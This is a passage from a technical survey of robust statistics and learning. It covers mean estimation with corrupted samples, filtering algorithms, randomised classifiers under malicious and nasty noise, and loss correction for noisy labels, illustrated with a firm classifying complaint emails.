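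This method relies on the adversary being able only to add points. By the variance formula, added points cannot shift the mean by more than 0.051 at ε = 0.05 without pushing the variance above 1. An adversary who can also delete clean points can shift the mean further without exceeding that variance. Deleting the 5% of clean points furthest out in some direction lowers the variance in that direction by about 0.24. The adversary can then add the same number of points at distance 2.4 from the centre, all on one side, which brings the variance back to exactly 1 and shifts the mean by 0.12. In general, deleting the tails lets the adversary shift the mean by order ε√log(1/ε) without raising the variance above 1.

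Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart prove a statistical query lower bound from a more elaborate version of this idea. As in the bound for regression with clean inputs, the corruption hides a signal that lies in a single unknown direction. In that direction, the corrupted data match the mean, variance and several higher moments of a standard normal distribution, even though the clean data have a different mean. A statistical query algorithm with error of order ε needs running time d raised to a power that grows without limit as ε shrinks. They also give an algorithm with roughly this running time, so the bound cannot be improved by much. The bound covers total-variation and strong contamination, but not Huber's model.

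Letting the adversary see the data before corrupting it makes no such difference. In the 2017 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues, the adversary inspects the clean sample before adding points, and the efficient algorithm still achieves an error of order ε. They call this adversary "strong", although the usual strong adversary can also delete points. Bahng and Zhang state that an efficient algorithm achieves an error of order ε for normal data under strong contamination. If their adversary can replace points, as their definition allows, that claim conflicts with the evidence from statistical queries, and ε√log(1/ε) is the safer figure.

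Knowing more about the corrupted points can remove the error floor. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) assumes that each outlier comes from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the clean data but a different mean, which makes consistent estimation possible. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) studies another restricted model where the error can vanish, even when most of the sample is corrupted. An analyst needs a specific reason to believe such assumptions, since Huber's model permits outliers that violate both.

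### Almost linear running time

The 2017 algorithm runs in polynomial time but is slow. With n observations in d dimensions, it takes about nd² steps, or 4 × 10¹⁴ for 4 million observations in 10,000 dimensions. Reading the data takes only nd steps, or 4 × 10¹⁰. In 2023, Diakonikolas and colleagues came close to that minimum. Under Huber contamination of normal data with known covariance, their algorithm has an error of order ε and uses about d/ε² observations. It takes about nd steps, up to logarithmic factors, plus a separate term of slightly more than 1/ε² steps. Earlier methods this fast had a larger error, of order ε√log(1/ε).

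Much of the time saving comes from choosing the directions at random. Checking a few fixed directions in each round is risky because the corrupted points could lie at right angles to all of them. The 2023 algorithm starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the excess covariance, which is the data's covariance matrix minus roughly that of clean data. This turns the vector towards directions with too much variance but leaves it partly random.

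Sometimes, however, two or three directions hold nearly all of the excess variance, and every random vector points almost the same way. If the algorithm finds that the random directions are nearly perpendicular, it filters in many of them at once. If they nearly coincide, it sets aside one of the dominant directions and continues with the rest. The slower 2017 algorithm can handle the few directions left over at the end.

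The same paper gives the first polynomial-time algorithm with the optimal order of error, σε, for linear regression under Huber contamination, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the inputs are standard normal. The algorithm turns regression into mean estimation by using the fact that, among clean observations with about the same outcome, the inputs are nearly normal and their mean is proportional to the vector of regression coefficients. *RobustLDS* (2026), a paper on learning dynamical systems from corrupted data, still lists this as the almost linear-time method for regression.

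These guarantees give rates only up to unspecified constants, and they hold only for ε below some small constant. They also require more than light tails, because the best possible error for general distributions with known covariance and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's is of order ε√log(1/ε), even in one dimension. An error of order ε requires something closer to normality, such as symmetry and enough data near the centre in every direction.

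### When most of the parameters are zero

Often only a few of the parameters matter. For example, a few genes may respond to a drug while thousands of others do not, so the mean change is zero in all but k of the d coordinates. With clean normal data, an analyst who knows k but not which coordinates are nonzero needs only about k log(d)/ε² observations for an error of ε. For d = 10,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is about 37,000 observations instead of 4 million, ignoring constants.

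With unlimited computing time, contamination does not change the number of observations needed, because the analyst can examine all of the roughly 3 × 10³³ sets of ten coordinates. Known efficient methods need about k² log(d)/ε² observations, or 370,000 in the example.

The square arises because the filter must find excess variance in directions that involve only k coordinates, and finding the best one is computationally hard. A feasible substitute is to search the covariance matrix for the k² entries that deviate most from what clean data would give, since a direction with k nonzero coordinates involves k² entries. There are far more ways to choose k² entries freely than to choose k coordinates, so chance patterns are more common and the algorithm needs more data to rule them out.

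Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart show that statistical query algorithms need a number of observations that grows nearly quadratically in k, and this bound holds in Huber's model. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) achieves an error of order ε in polynomial time with about k² log(d)/ε² observations, for both means and sparse regression. Efficient algorithms can therefore be more accurate when the adversary cannot delete points, but they still need the extra observations.

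The known methods were also slow for many kinds of clean data. In each round they solved a large optimisation problem, which takes at least d⁴ steps with existing solvers, or 10¹⁶ in 10,000 dimensions. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (Iakovidis and Pensia, 2026) gives an algorithm that reduces the dependence on the dimension to about d², or 10⁸, with additional factors that depend on k and ε and are modest only when k is small. The algorithm links every pair of strongly correlated coordinates, then searches small neighbourhoods of linked coordinates instead of the whole matrix. A variant that uses more data runs in about d^1.72 time, again with a factor that depends on k.

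Under strong contamination, both versions have an error of order ε, up to logarithmic factors, when the clean data have known covariance and light tails. Iakovidis and Pensia also found that earlier proofs for this class of distributions used an inequality that does not apply to all of them, so the published guarantee had been proved only for narrower cases such as normal data. They give a correct proof for the whole class.

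### Experiments

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reported the first practical tests, comparing a filter with simple pruning, the geometric median and several other methods on a laptop. The filter had the smallest error in every simulation. The theory behind the filter assumes far more observations than dimensions, but many real data sets have about as many dimensions as observations, or more.

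Anderson and Phillips (2025) tested that case in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*. They simulated normal data in 500 dimensions, corrupted 10% of the observations according to Huber's model, and averaged the errors over five runs. Besides the filter described above, they tried *quantum entropy scoring*, which scores each point in all directions at once and gives more weight to directions with more variance.

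| Method | Error, n = 500 | Error, n = 200 | Seconds, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 2.47 | 2.74 | 0.0002 |
| Filter, usual threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.48 |
| Filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.20 |
| Entropy scoring, usual threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.70 |
| Entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| Gradient descent on the weights of the points | 1.08 | 1.68 | 82 |
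| Semidefinite programming, corrected threshold | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1,183 |

With the usual threshold, the filter was more than five times worse than doing nothing. The threshold for 10% corruption is a variance of 1.69. But when there are as many dimensions as observations, chance alone gives a clean sample a variance of about (1 + √(d/n))² = 4 in its most variable direction. The variance therefore stayed above the threshold, and the filter kept deleting observations until only a few remained. Anderson and Phillips added the missing term for sample size, which raises the threshold to about 6.

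The corrected methods then did about as well as possible. The mean of the roughly 450 clean observations has an expected error of about √(500/450) = 1.05, so almost all of their remaining error was ordinary sampling error. The median of each coordinate did much worse, and at high corruption rates it was even worse than the mean, as in the calculation for 10,000 dimensions.

Estimating the mean was harder on real data. Anderson and Phillips had ChatGPT write 400 sentences that use "field" for a piece of land and 400 that use it for an area of study. Four language models turned each occurrence of the word into a list of 384 to 768 numbers. The task was to estimate the mean for the first meaning after replacing up to 45% of its examples with examples of the second. The filter failed badly with all four models, doing worse than the ordinary mean even with no corruption. The theory predicts this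 when the covariance is wrong, as it was here because the researchers had adjusted the data only for overall spread, not for differences between directions.

Entropy scoring gave estimates close to the mean of the clean examples with all four models. It also beat the ordinary mean on 2,048-dimensional representations of cat pictures mixed with dog pictures, and on 300-dimensional representations of pleasant and unpleasant words. No theorem covers these cases, and the outliers came from a natural second group, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work against an adversary who designs outliers to defeat it.

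On real data, the entropy method also needed a stopping rule. Anderson and Phillips stopped it once it had removed twice the expected corrupted fraction, and it did much worse without this limit. The limit agrees with the theory, in which a filter removes at most about εn corrupted points and, on average, no more clean points than corrupted ones. An analyst who expects 5% corruption and finds that a filter has deleted 30% of the data should therefore suspect the assumed covariance or the threshold before concluding that corruption is much higher than expected.

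## Training a classifier when whole examples may be corrupted

Filtering protects an estimate of a mean, but the firm with 10,000 labelled emails wants a program that sorts later emails correctly. A training example may have the wrong text, the wrong label or both. The program only has to do well on clean data, so its error is the share of clean emails it labels wrongly.

In the cases below, ε = 0.1, so about 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples are corrupt. One of the candidate rules labels every genuine email correctly, but the firm doesn't know which.

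### Why ERM can err on 2ε of the clean cases

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the rule with the fewest errors on the training file. The correct rule errs only on corrupted examples, so it makes at most 1,000 errors, and ERM's rule makes no more than that. But all of those errors may fall on the 9,000 clean emails still in the file. Under nasty noise, the adversary has also removed 1,000 clean emails of its choice, and ERM's rule may be wrong about every one of them. ERM's rule can therefore err on 2,000 of the original 10,000 clean emails, which is 20%, or 2ε.

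Malicious noise does less damage because the adversary can't choose which examples to replace, so the 9,000 surviving clean emails are a fair sample of all genuine emails. The rule that ERM picks makes at most 1,000 errors on them, so its error rate is at most 11.1%, or ε/(1 − ε), apart from sampling error.

No method that outputs a fixed rule can guarantee an error below 2ε under nasty noise. Blanc attributes the proof to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, who introduced nasty noise in 2002. The proof relies on one input that occurs very often. Suppose the same automated message makes up 20% of genuine emails, and two candidate rules disagree only about this message. The clean file has about 2,000 copies, all with the same label, and the adversary changes the label on half of them. Whichever rule is correct, the firm now sees 1,000 copies marked "complaint" and 1,000 marked "other". A fixed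 rule has to pick one label, and if it picks the wrong one, it errs on 20% of genuine emails. More data does not help, because the split stays even.

A smaller version of this example works in Huber's model. If the message makes up 11.1% of genuine emails, its genuine copies are 0.9 × 11.1% = 10% of the training data. Q can consist entirely of copies with the wrong label, which make up another 10%. The 11.1% is the threshold ε/(1 − ε) from the calculation of irreducible error, at which two clean distributions can produce the same data. A fixed rule therefore can't guarantee an error below 11.1% under Huber contamination, and ERM achieves an error of 11.1% even under malicious noise.

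ERM can still do badly when no single message is that frequent. If two rules disagree on many different emails that together make up 20% of the total, the adversary can make the labels on those emails look like coin tosses. Both rules then fit the file about equally well, and ERM may pick the wrong one.

### Letting the classifier guess

A classifier that labels the automated message by tossing a coin gets half of the copies wrong. Its error is 10% whichever rule is correct, whereas a fixed rule's error could be 20%. A *randomised classifier* extends this to every input by giving each label a probability.

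In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no randomised classifier can guarantee an error below half of ε/(1 − ε) under malicious noise. They could reach this limit only with more training examples than there are possible inputs. With a realistic sample, their method reduced the error of a fixed rule by only one seventh. In April 2026, Blanc reached the limit with a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension divided by τ², where τ is the extra error that vanishes with more data. The table gives the best possible guarantees, omitting τ.

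| Corruption | Fixed classifier | At ε = 0.1 | Randomised classifier | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination or malicious noise | ε/(1 − ε) | 11.1% | ε/(2(1 − ε)) | 5.6% |
| Nasty noise, unknown input distribution | 2ε | 20% | 1.5ε | 15% |
| Nasty noise, known input distribution | 2ε | 20% | ε | 10% |
| Nasty noise that affects only labels | 2ε | 20% | ε | 10% |

The 15% was a surprise because the best earlier lower bound for randomised classifiers under nasty noise was only ε. To see where it comes from, suppose genuine emails follow hundreds of templates. Templates A and B each make up 10% of the emails, and the other templates are all rare. The firm does not know these shares. The adversary removes almost every copy of B, mislabels the few that remain, and fills the gap with mislabelled copies of A.

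In the corrupted file, half the copies of A carry each label, so the classifier can do no better than chance on A, which adds 5% to its error. B looks like any other rare template with a consistent label, so the classifier learns the wrong label and misclassifies all of B, which adds another 10%.

If the firm knows how often each template occurs among genuine emails, it can see that B has almost disappeared and that its label is unreliable. Guessing on B as well brings the total down to 10%. This is the advantage of knowing the input distribution, and a clean sample of unlabelled emails is enough to gain it without a complete description of that distribution.

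The adversary in this example need not react to the sample, so the 15% limit also applies to total-variation contamination. Blanc and colleagues' conversion from malicious to nasty noise gives the same figure, 0.056 × 0.9 + 0.1 ≈ 0.15, so nobody can improve the conversion in general.

### A linear loss and a game

Blanc's proof for malicious noise starts from a loss that compares the classifier with one candidate rule, c. Let y be an example's label, +1 for "complaint" and −1 for "other", and let h(x) be a number between −1 and 1 such that the classifier answers "complaint" with probability (1 + h(x))/2. The loss on one example is

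c(x)y(2 − h(x)y) − h(x)y.

If c agrees with the label, this equals 2 − 2h(x)y, which is four times the probability that the classifier gets the label wrong. If c disagrees with the label, it equals −2. The average loss is therefore at most zero when the classifier's expected number of errors on the examples where c agrees with the label is at most half the number of examples where c disagrees.

Now suppose c is the correct rule. Only corrupted examples contradict it, so at most 1,000 examples do, and the classifier makes at most 500 expected errors on the others. These include all 9,000 clean emails, so the expected error on clean emails is at most 500/9,000 = 5.6%. Under nasty noise, the classifier may also misclassify the 1,000 emails that the adversary removed, which raises the bound to 1,500 errors in 10,000, or 15%.

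Since the learner doesn't know which rule is correct, it needs a classifier whose average loss is at most zero for every candidate rule. This can be treated as a game in which the learner picks a classifier to minimize the average loss and an opponent picks a candidate rule to maximize it. The loss is linear in h, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If the learner can keep the average loss at or below zero whenever it knows the opponent's mixture of rules, then some single classifier does so against every rule.

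Breaking even against a known mixture is easy. For each email, the learner favors the majority answer more strongly than the rules in the mixture do. If 60% of the rules vote "complaint", the learner can answer "complaint" with any probability between 67% and 75%. Blanc gets a suitable probability by drawing seven rules at random from the mixture, then using their majority vote with probability 16/19 and just one of the seven otherwise.

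The algorithm builds a suitable mixture in rounds. In each round it finds the candidate rule against which the current classifier has the highest loss, and adds some of that rule to the mixture. Finding this rule is an ordinary weighted ERM problem, in which an example the classifier gets wrong counts up to three times as much as one it gets right. The number of rounds is proportional to 1/τ.

The algorithm doesn't use ε. If the file has less corruption than the firm feared, fewer examples contradict the correct rule, and the bound on the error is lower. On a clean file, the bound is close to zero.

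The majority votes are necessary. Suppose there are ten templates and each candidate rule marks exactly one of them as a complaint. If every label in the file is "other", a classifier that picks one of these rules at random always marks some template as a complaint, but a majority vote of three different rules marks none. Blanc uses this class of rules to show that mixtures of single candidate rules can't guarantee an error below 10% under malicious noise at ε = 0.1.

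For label-only corruption, Blanc uses a different loss, and no single algorithm is optimal for both problems. Suppose copies of one message make up 30% of a large file, with two thirds marked "complaint" and one third "other". Malicious noise at a rate of 10% could have produced this if "complaint" is correct. To stay within the optimal error in that case, the classifier must answer "complaint" at least three quarters of the time. Label errors at a rate of 20% could have produced the same file if "other" is correct, and the classifier must then answer "complaint" at most two thirds of the time. An analyst who is unsure whether the inputs are clean can use the algorithm for malicious noise, which still guarantees an error of 1.5ε when only labels are wrong.

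### When a fixed classifier can match these errors

Some organisations can't use a program that gives different answers to the same email on different days. They can make the random choices in advance, so that each possible email has one permanent answer. In practice, the program computes the answer from the email's text and a secret random number drawn once.

Blanc proves that this adds an error of order √(p ln(1/δ)), where p is the probability of the most common input and δ is the accepted chance of failure. If no message makes up more than one in a million emails and δ = 1%, the added error is about 0.2 percentage points, ignoring constants. If one message makes up 20% of emails, the formula gives 96 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing.

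Frequent inputs are therefore the only obstacle to a fixed classifier, and they are the easiest to check by hand. In the example above, someone at the firm can learn the right label for 20% of all emails by reading the automated message once.

If the coins are tossed in advance, two complaints that differ only by a comma may get different labels. Where this matters, it may be better to keep the probabilities and send emails with values near 50% to a person.

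### Why linear classifiers are hard to train

ERM is often infeasible for rich sets of rules, and corrupted data can make it hard even for simple ones. A *linear classifier*, one of the simplest rules, adds up weighted features of an email and labels the email a complaint if the total exceeds a cutoff.

Training a linear classifier on clean data is easy. Each example gives one inequality that the weights must satisfy, and standard software finds weights that satisfy them all. If 1,000 of 10,000 examples are corrupted, there may be no such weights, and training then requires choosing which inequalities to drop. The number of ways to choose 1,000 examples from 10,000 has about 1,400 digits. There are better strategies than trying them all, but finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard, which means that a method that is fast on every data set could also be used to quickly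 solve a large family of problems widely thought to have no fast solution.

Ordinary training software avoids the difficulty by minimising a smoother loss, as logistic regression does, but the guarantees above do not cover that loss. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm, whether or not it minimises the number of errors, can learn linear classifiers accurately from arbitrarily wrong labels when the inputs can follow any distribution, even if the inputs are clean. An efficient method therefore has to assume something about the inputs.

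### Polynomials and filtering

A common assumption is that the inputs are *hypercontractive*, meaning that polynomials of the inputs rarely take values far above their average size. Normal distributions and lists of independent coin tosses have this property.

For many sets of rules, a low-degree polynomial can then approximate the correct rule, taking values near 1 on most genuine complaints and near −1 on most other emails. The learner finds the polynomial with the smallest total absolute error on the labels, which standard software can do quickly if the degree is low. It classifies each email by whether the polynomial's value is above a cutoff.

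Fitting a polynomial to the labels works when only labels are corrupt, but a single corrupted input can ruin the fit. If the polynomial includes the cube of a feature, an input of 100 produces a value of a million, while the label is 1 or −1. That one input adds about 100 to the average error over 10,000 examples, even for a polynomial that fits every genuine email well, so minimizing the error yields a different polynomial.

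Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, solved this by filtering the inputs before fitting. Their filter resembles the one for means, except that it looks for suspicious polynomials instead of suspicious directions:

1. Search for a low-degree polynomial that is small on average for clean inputs but has a large average on the training file.
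2. Remove the training examples on which it is largest. Set the cutoff so that the share of training examples beyond it is well above the share of clean inputs.
3. Repeat until no such polynomial remains.

This is enough to keep any remaining corrupted example from ruining the fit, even if the training file still contains many. Let q be the unknown polynomial that imitates the correct rule. Since q is close to 1 or −1 on most clean inputs, q² − 1 is close to zero on average. After filtering, its average on the training file is small too, so q can be above 2 or below −2 on only a few remaining examples, and together they add little to the error. Any other corrupted example adds at most 3, the distance from 2 to −1.

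Under nasty noise, the error is at most 2ε + τ, the same bound as for empirical risk minimization (ERM). Researchers had widely believed that polynomials of this sort could protect only against wrong labels. At fixed accuracy, the running time in the 2025 paper matches the best known for label noise alone for several standard sets of rules.

The paper also covers files in which most of the examples are corrupt, provided the adversary only adds examples. The error is then at most the number of mistakes the best candidate rule makes on the whole file, divided by the number of clean examples. If someone adds 10,000 examples to 10,000 clean ones and the best rule makes 1,000 mistakes in total, the bound is 10%, even though half the file is corrupt. But the bound rises to 100%, which makes it useless, if all the added examples contradict that rule.

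This guarantee needs a stronger kind of approximation, with one polynomial just above the rule and another just below it. For rules that require k linear conditions to hold at once, this stronger requirement raises the exponent in the running time from order log k to order k⁶.

### Reaching ε in polynomial time

When the input distribution is known, the best possible error is ε, but Blanc's method for reaching it searches an enormous set of classifiers. Blanc left open whether a faster method exists. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues answered this with two algorithms in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (September 2026).

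Both use Blanc's idea of working out how much corruption there must have been if each candidate rule were correct. Labels that contradict the rule are one sign of corruption. Another is a difference between the training inputs and a clean, unlabelled reference sample, such as the missing copies of template B. The classifier may disagree with each candidate on at most the share of emails that the candidate implies were corrupted. For the correct rule, this limit is at most ε, apart from sampling error.

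The first algorithm finds such a classifier over a series of rounds. In each round, it combines a mixture of rules into a classifier by majority vote, then uses ERM to shift the mixture towards rules for which the classifiers so far have exceeded their allowance. A standard result on repeated decisions bounds the average excess for every candidate, including the correct one, which the algorithm never has to identify. The final classifier picks a round at random and uses that round's majority vote.

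The second algorithm replaces ERM with low-degree polynomials and filters the training set again in every round. Apart from a small initial loss, the filtering removes no more clean examples than corrupted ones, however many rounds there are, so it doesn't use up the clean data. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra completed the proof for this algorithm, and Klivans and colleagues checked it. No efficient method had previously achieved ε + τ, even for a single linear classifier with normally distributed inputs.

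"Efficient" here means that the running time is polynomial in the number of features, d, for any fixed τ. For a linear classifier with independent standard normal features, the running time is d raised to a power of order 1/τ², up to logarithmic factors. With τ = 0.1 and 100 features, that is about 10²⁰⁰ steps, ignoring the constants and logarithms in the exponent. Decision trees are easier because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the tree's size to τ. For a tree of size 100 whose inputs are independent coin tosses, the same rough calculation, with the same τ and number of features, gives about 10¹⁴ steps.

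The ERM-based algorithm has a similar problem. The proof uses (300/τ)⁴ rounds, about 10¹⁵ for τ = 0.05, and each round requires a run of ERM. Far fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover that case.

### What a practitioner can use now

Blanc's algorithm for malicious noise is the most practical of these methods. It needs neither ε nor a clean reference sample, and any training software that accepts weights on examples can replace ERM. For a linear classifier with 100 features and τ = 0.05, it needs about 40,000 examples and 20 rounds, ignoring constants. Blanc's paper contains proofs but no experiments, and the guarantee no longer holds when ordinary software replaces exact ERM. A firm that tries the algorithm should compare it with its usual classifier on a few hundred emails whose source and labels the firm has checked.

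An easier step is to sort the training file by text and look for frequently repeated emails whose copies have conflicting labels. The worst cases for a fixed classifier depend on such emails, and correcting their labels takes little time.

The algorithms that reach an error of ε need a large, clean sample of unlabelled inputs. The firm can take one straight from its mail server if careless workers cause the errors, but not if a competitor sends fake complaints, because those are on the server too. For the linear classifier above, the 2026 algorithm based on ERM needs about 60 million clean emails, again ignoring constants.

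It is also hard to know whether real inputs are hypercontractive, or whether a low-degree polynomial can approximate the correct rule. Klivans and colleagues describe algorithms that test the assumption about the inputs and either return a classifier with a guarantee or return no classifier. This is safer than assuming that word counts behave like independent normal variables. These tests require the same stronger approximation as the result for mostly corrupt files.

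The guarantees assume that some candidate rule classifies every genuine email correctly, which is rarely true of real text. If the best rule is wrong about 3% of them, we can count those emails as additional corruption. With a known input distribution and ε = 0.1, the classifier may then disagree with the best rule on up to 13% of emails and misclassify up to 16% of genuine ones.

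## Training a classifier when only labels may be wrong

When the firm takes 10,000 emails from its own server and pays people to label them, every text is genuine and only the labels may be wrong. The accuracy its classifier can reach then depends on how the label errors are distributed across the emails. The firm may know something about this, for example which workers were careless or which kinds of email confuse people.

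Real emails can also be ambiguous. Let p(x) be the probability that a careful reader would call email x a complaint. The best classifier labels x a complaint when p(x) is above one half, but its label will still sometimes differ from a careful reader's. A classifier's *excess error* is its error rate minus the best classifier's.

### From uniform flips to arbitrary errors

Let ρ₁ be the probability that a worker marks a true complaint as "other", and ρ₀ the probability of the opposite mistake. Among emails like x, the share with the label "complaint" is

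p̃(x) = (1 − ρ₁)p(x) + ρ₀(1 − p(x)).

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that this holds even if both rates vary from email to email. The usual assumptions about label noise differ in how much they allow these rates to vary.

*Uniform flips* are the strongest assumption. Both rates equal the same number ρ, below one half, for every email. A rule with clean error e disagrees with the noisy labels on a share ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e of the emails. With ρ = 0.2, rules with clean errors of 5% and 10% have noisy errors of 23% and 26%. The better rule still has fewer errors, so ERM works without adjustment and the firm doesn't need to know ρ. But the gap between the rules shrinks to 60% of its clean size, so detecting it takes roughly 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as much data, and 25 times as much at ρ = 0.4.

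This applies to empirical risk minimization that counts errors. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio that linear classifiers trained with standard convex losses can do little better than guessing, even when every label is equally likely to be flipped.

Under *class-conditional noise*, each class can have a different rate of wrong labels. Hurried workers might miss 40% of complaints but mislabel only 10% of other emails. The firm can still learn the best classifier, but it has to know or estimate both rates.

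Under *bounded instance-dependent noise*, or Massart noise, each email has its own flip rate, up to a maximum ρmax below one half. Menon and colleagues prove that if an email's flip rate does not depend on its true class, p̃(x) is above one half exactly when p(x) is. The best classifier for the noisy labels is then also the best for the clean ones, and a classifier's excess error on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρmax) times its excess error on noisy labels.

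Computing time can still be an obstacle. The efficient algorithms that Menon and colleagues surveyed in 2016 often assumed that a linear classifier gets every clean label right and that the inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere.

The guarantee also holds only for a cutoff of one half. Suppose missing a complaint is so harmful that the firm wants a person to read every email with p(x) above 0.2. The matching cutoff for p̃(x) is 0.26 where workers flip 10% of labels and 0.38 where they flip 30%, so the firm needs to know the flip rate for each kind of email.

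*Arbitrary noise* has no restriction, and some excess error can remain however much data the firm collects.

| Assumption | What is learnable | What the analyst must know | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | The best classifier | That ρ is below 1/2 | Excess error grows by up to 1/(1 − 2ρ) |
| Class-conditional | The best classifier, after a correction | Both rates | Errors in p̃(x) grow by 1/(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀) |
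| Bounded, equal for both classes at each input | The best classifier for a cutoff of 1/2 | That ρmax is below 1/2 | Excess error grows by up to 1/(1 − 2ρmax) |
| Arbitrary | A classifier with some irreducible excess error | Nothing | Depends on where the errors fall |

### Loss correction

With the rates for hurried workers, the noise matrix is:

| | Labelled "complaint" | Labelled "other" |
|---|---|---|
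| True complaint | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| True "other" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The formula becomes p̃(x) = 0.1 + 0.5p(x). If p(x) = 0.7, only 45 in 100 such emails have the label "complaint", so a classifier that ignores the noise predicts "other". It makes the same mistake on every email with p(x) between 0.5 and 0.8.

*Loss correction* changes the penalties to compensate. Let L₁ be the ordinary loss of an answer if the label is "complaint", and L₀ the loss if it is "other". Training then uses

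- 1.8L₁ − 0.8L₀ if the worker chose "complaint";
- 1.2L₀ − 0.2L₁ if the worker chose "other".

For a true complaint, the corrected loss averages 0.6(1.8L₁ − 0.8L₀) + 0.4(1.2L₀ − 0.2L₁) = L₁, and for a true "other" it averages L₀. So the corrected loss on noisy labels equals, on average, the ordinary loss on clean labels. Menon and colleagues credit this kind of correction to a 2013 paper by Natarajan and others.

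The correction recovers the clean probability as p(x) = (p̃(x) − 0.1)/0.5, which doubles any sampling error in p̃(x). The denominator is 1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀, so if ρ₁ + ρ₀ = 1, it is zero and the labels contain no information.

The rates often come from *anchor points*, which Im and Grigas (2023) define in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* as inputs whose true label is certain. If workers marked 40 of 100 unmistakable complaints as "other", ρ₁ is about 0.4. Wrong rates can introduce new errors. If both rates are really 0.25, the correction above makes the classifier label every email with p(x) above 0.2 a complaint, although ignoring the noise would have been harmless.

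### When the error rate depends on the email

Suppose workers read short emails carefully but skim long ones. They miss 10% of short complaints and 70% of long ones, and they mislabel 10% of other emails of any length. If half of all complaints are long, the average ρ₁ is still 0.4, so the firm would use the same matrix as before.

Even an unmistakable long complaint now gets the label "complaint" only 30% of the time. The correction turns this into (0.3 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.4, so the classifier predicts "other" for every long complaint. A short email with p(x) = 0.4 gets the label "complaint" 42% of the time, which the correction turns into 0.64, so the classifier predicts "complaint". Without the correction, it would have correctly predicted "other".

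The right cutoffs for p̃(x) are 0.5 for short emails and 0.2 for long ones, but a single matrix implies 0.35 for both. Separate matrices would solve the problem if the firm knew that length mattered. Anchor points alone don't reveal this, because short anchor emails would suggest a ρ₁ of 0.1 and long ones 0.7.

### Huber contamination at each input

An analyst who can't describe how the rates vary may still be able to limit them. Suppose that at every input, contamination replaces the label with probability ε by a draw from an arbitrary distribution. If q(x) is the probability that this draw is "complaint", then

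p̃(x) = (1 − ε)p(x) + εq(x).

Take an email for which "complaint" is the likelier class. The most harmful contamination is q(x) = 0, which makes every replacement label "other". "Complaint" is still the more common label if (1 − ε)p(x) > 1/2, or

p(x) > 1/(2(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.2, the threshold is 0.625. If the clean probability of either the class or "other" is above this threshold, no q changes the best decision. The threshold rises to 0.83 at ε = 0.4 and to 1 at ε = 0.5.

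For emails with p(x) between 0.375 and 0.625, the labels may not show which class is likelier, even with unlimited data. If exactly half of the labels are "complaint", p(x) could be 0.6 with q(x) = 0.1, or 0.4 with q(x) = 0.9. When "complaint" is likelier, choosing the other class adds 2p(x) − 1 to the error, which is at most 0.25 in this range. If 8% of emails are this ambiguous, the excess error is at most 2%, apart from sampling error. With more than two classes, the likeliest class is still the most common label if its clean probability exceeds that of every other class by more than 0.25.

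### Why the spread of errors matters

This protection requires the rate of wrong labels to be at most ε for every kind of email, so an average of 20% is not enough. If every clean label is certain and 20% of the labels are wrong overall, a classifier that learns the majority label for each kind of email has the error shown in the table.

| Where the wrong labels fall | Error on clean emails |
|---|---|
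| 20% of the labels for every kind of email | 0% |
| 40% of the labels in half of the emails | 0% |
| 51% of the labels in 39% of the emails | 39% |
| All of the labels in 20% of the emails | 20% |

The 39% is close to 2ε, the limit for fixed classifiers under nasty noise. It is the worst case because a bare majority of wrong labels is enough to reverse a decision, and additional wrong labels on the same emails have no further effect.

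The last row could arise if one worker handled all the emails about a new product and confused the two buttons. The labels would be perfectly consistent, so nothing in the training file would reveal the problem. In the third row, the labels for the affected emails would look random, which is at least a warning sign.

### Relative signal strength

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turn this observation into a general theory. For two classes, they define the *relative signal strength* at an input as

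(p̃(x) − 1/2)/(p(x) − 1/2),

or zero if the ratio is negative. It compares how clearly the noisy labels favour the right answer with how clearly the clean labels do. If p(x) = 0.9 and p̃(x) = 0.7, it is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If p̃(x) = 0.45, it is zero, because the noisy labels favour the wrong answer. Uniform flips give 1 − 2ρ everywhere. Under the most harmful Huber contamination at ε = 0.2, the strength is 0.6 for an email with a certain label, 0.3 at p(x) = 0.7 and zero at 0.625.

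With more classes, the signal strength is the smallest of a set of ratios, one for each class. The numerator is how much more probable the most common noisy label is than that class under the noisy labels. The denominator is how much more probable the likeliest true class is than that class under the true labels. If the true class is certain and the noisy probabilities are 0.6 for that class and 0.3 and 0.1 for two others, the ratios for those two are 0.3 and 0.5, so the signal strength is 0.3.

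Now choose a level κ, and let m be the largest share of inputs whose signal strength may be κ or lower. With K classes, Zhu and colleagues prove that every learning method has a worst-case excess error of at least

(1 − 1/K)m + a term of order 1/(κ√n).

They also prove that ERM that ignores the noise has an excess error of at most

m + a term of order √(V/n)/κ,

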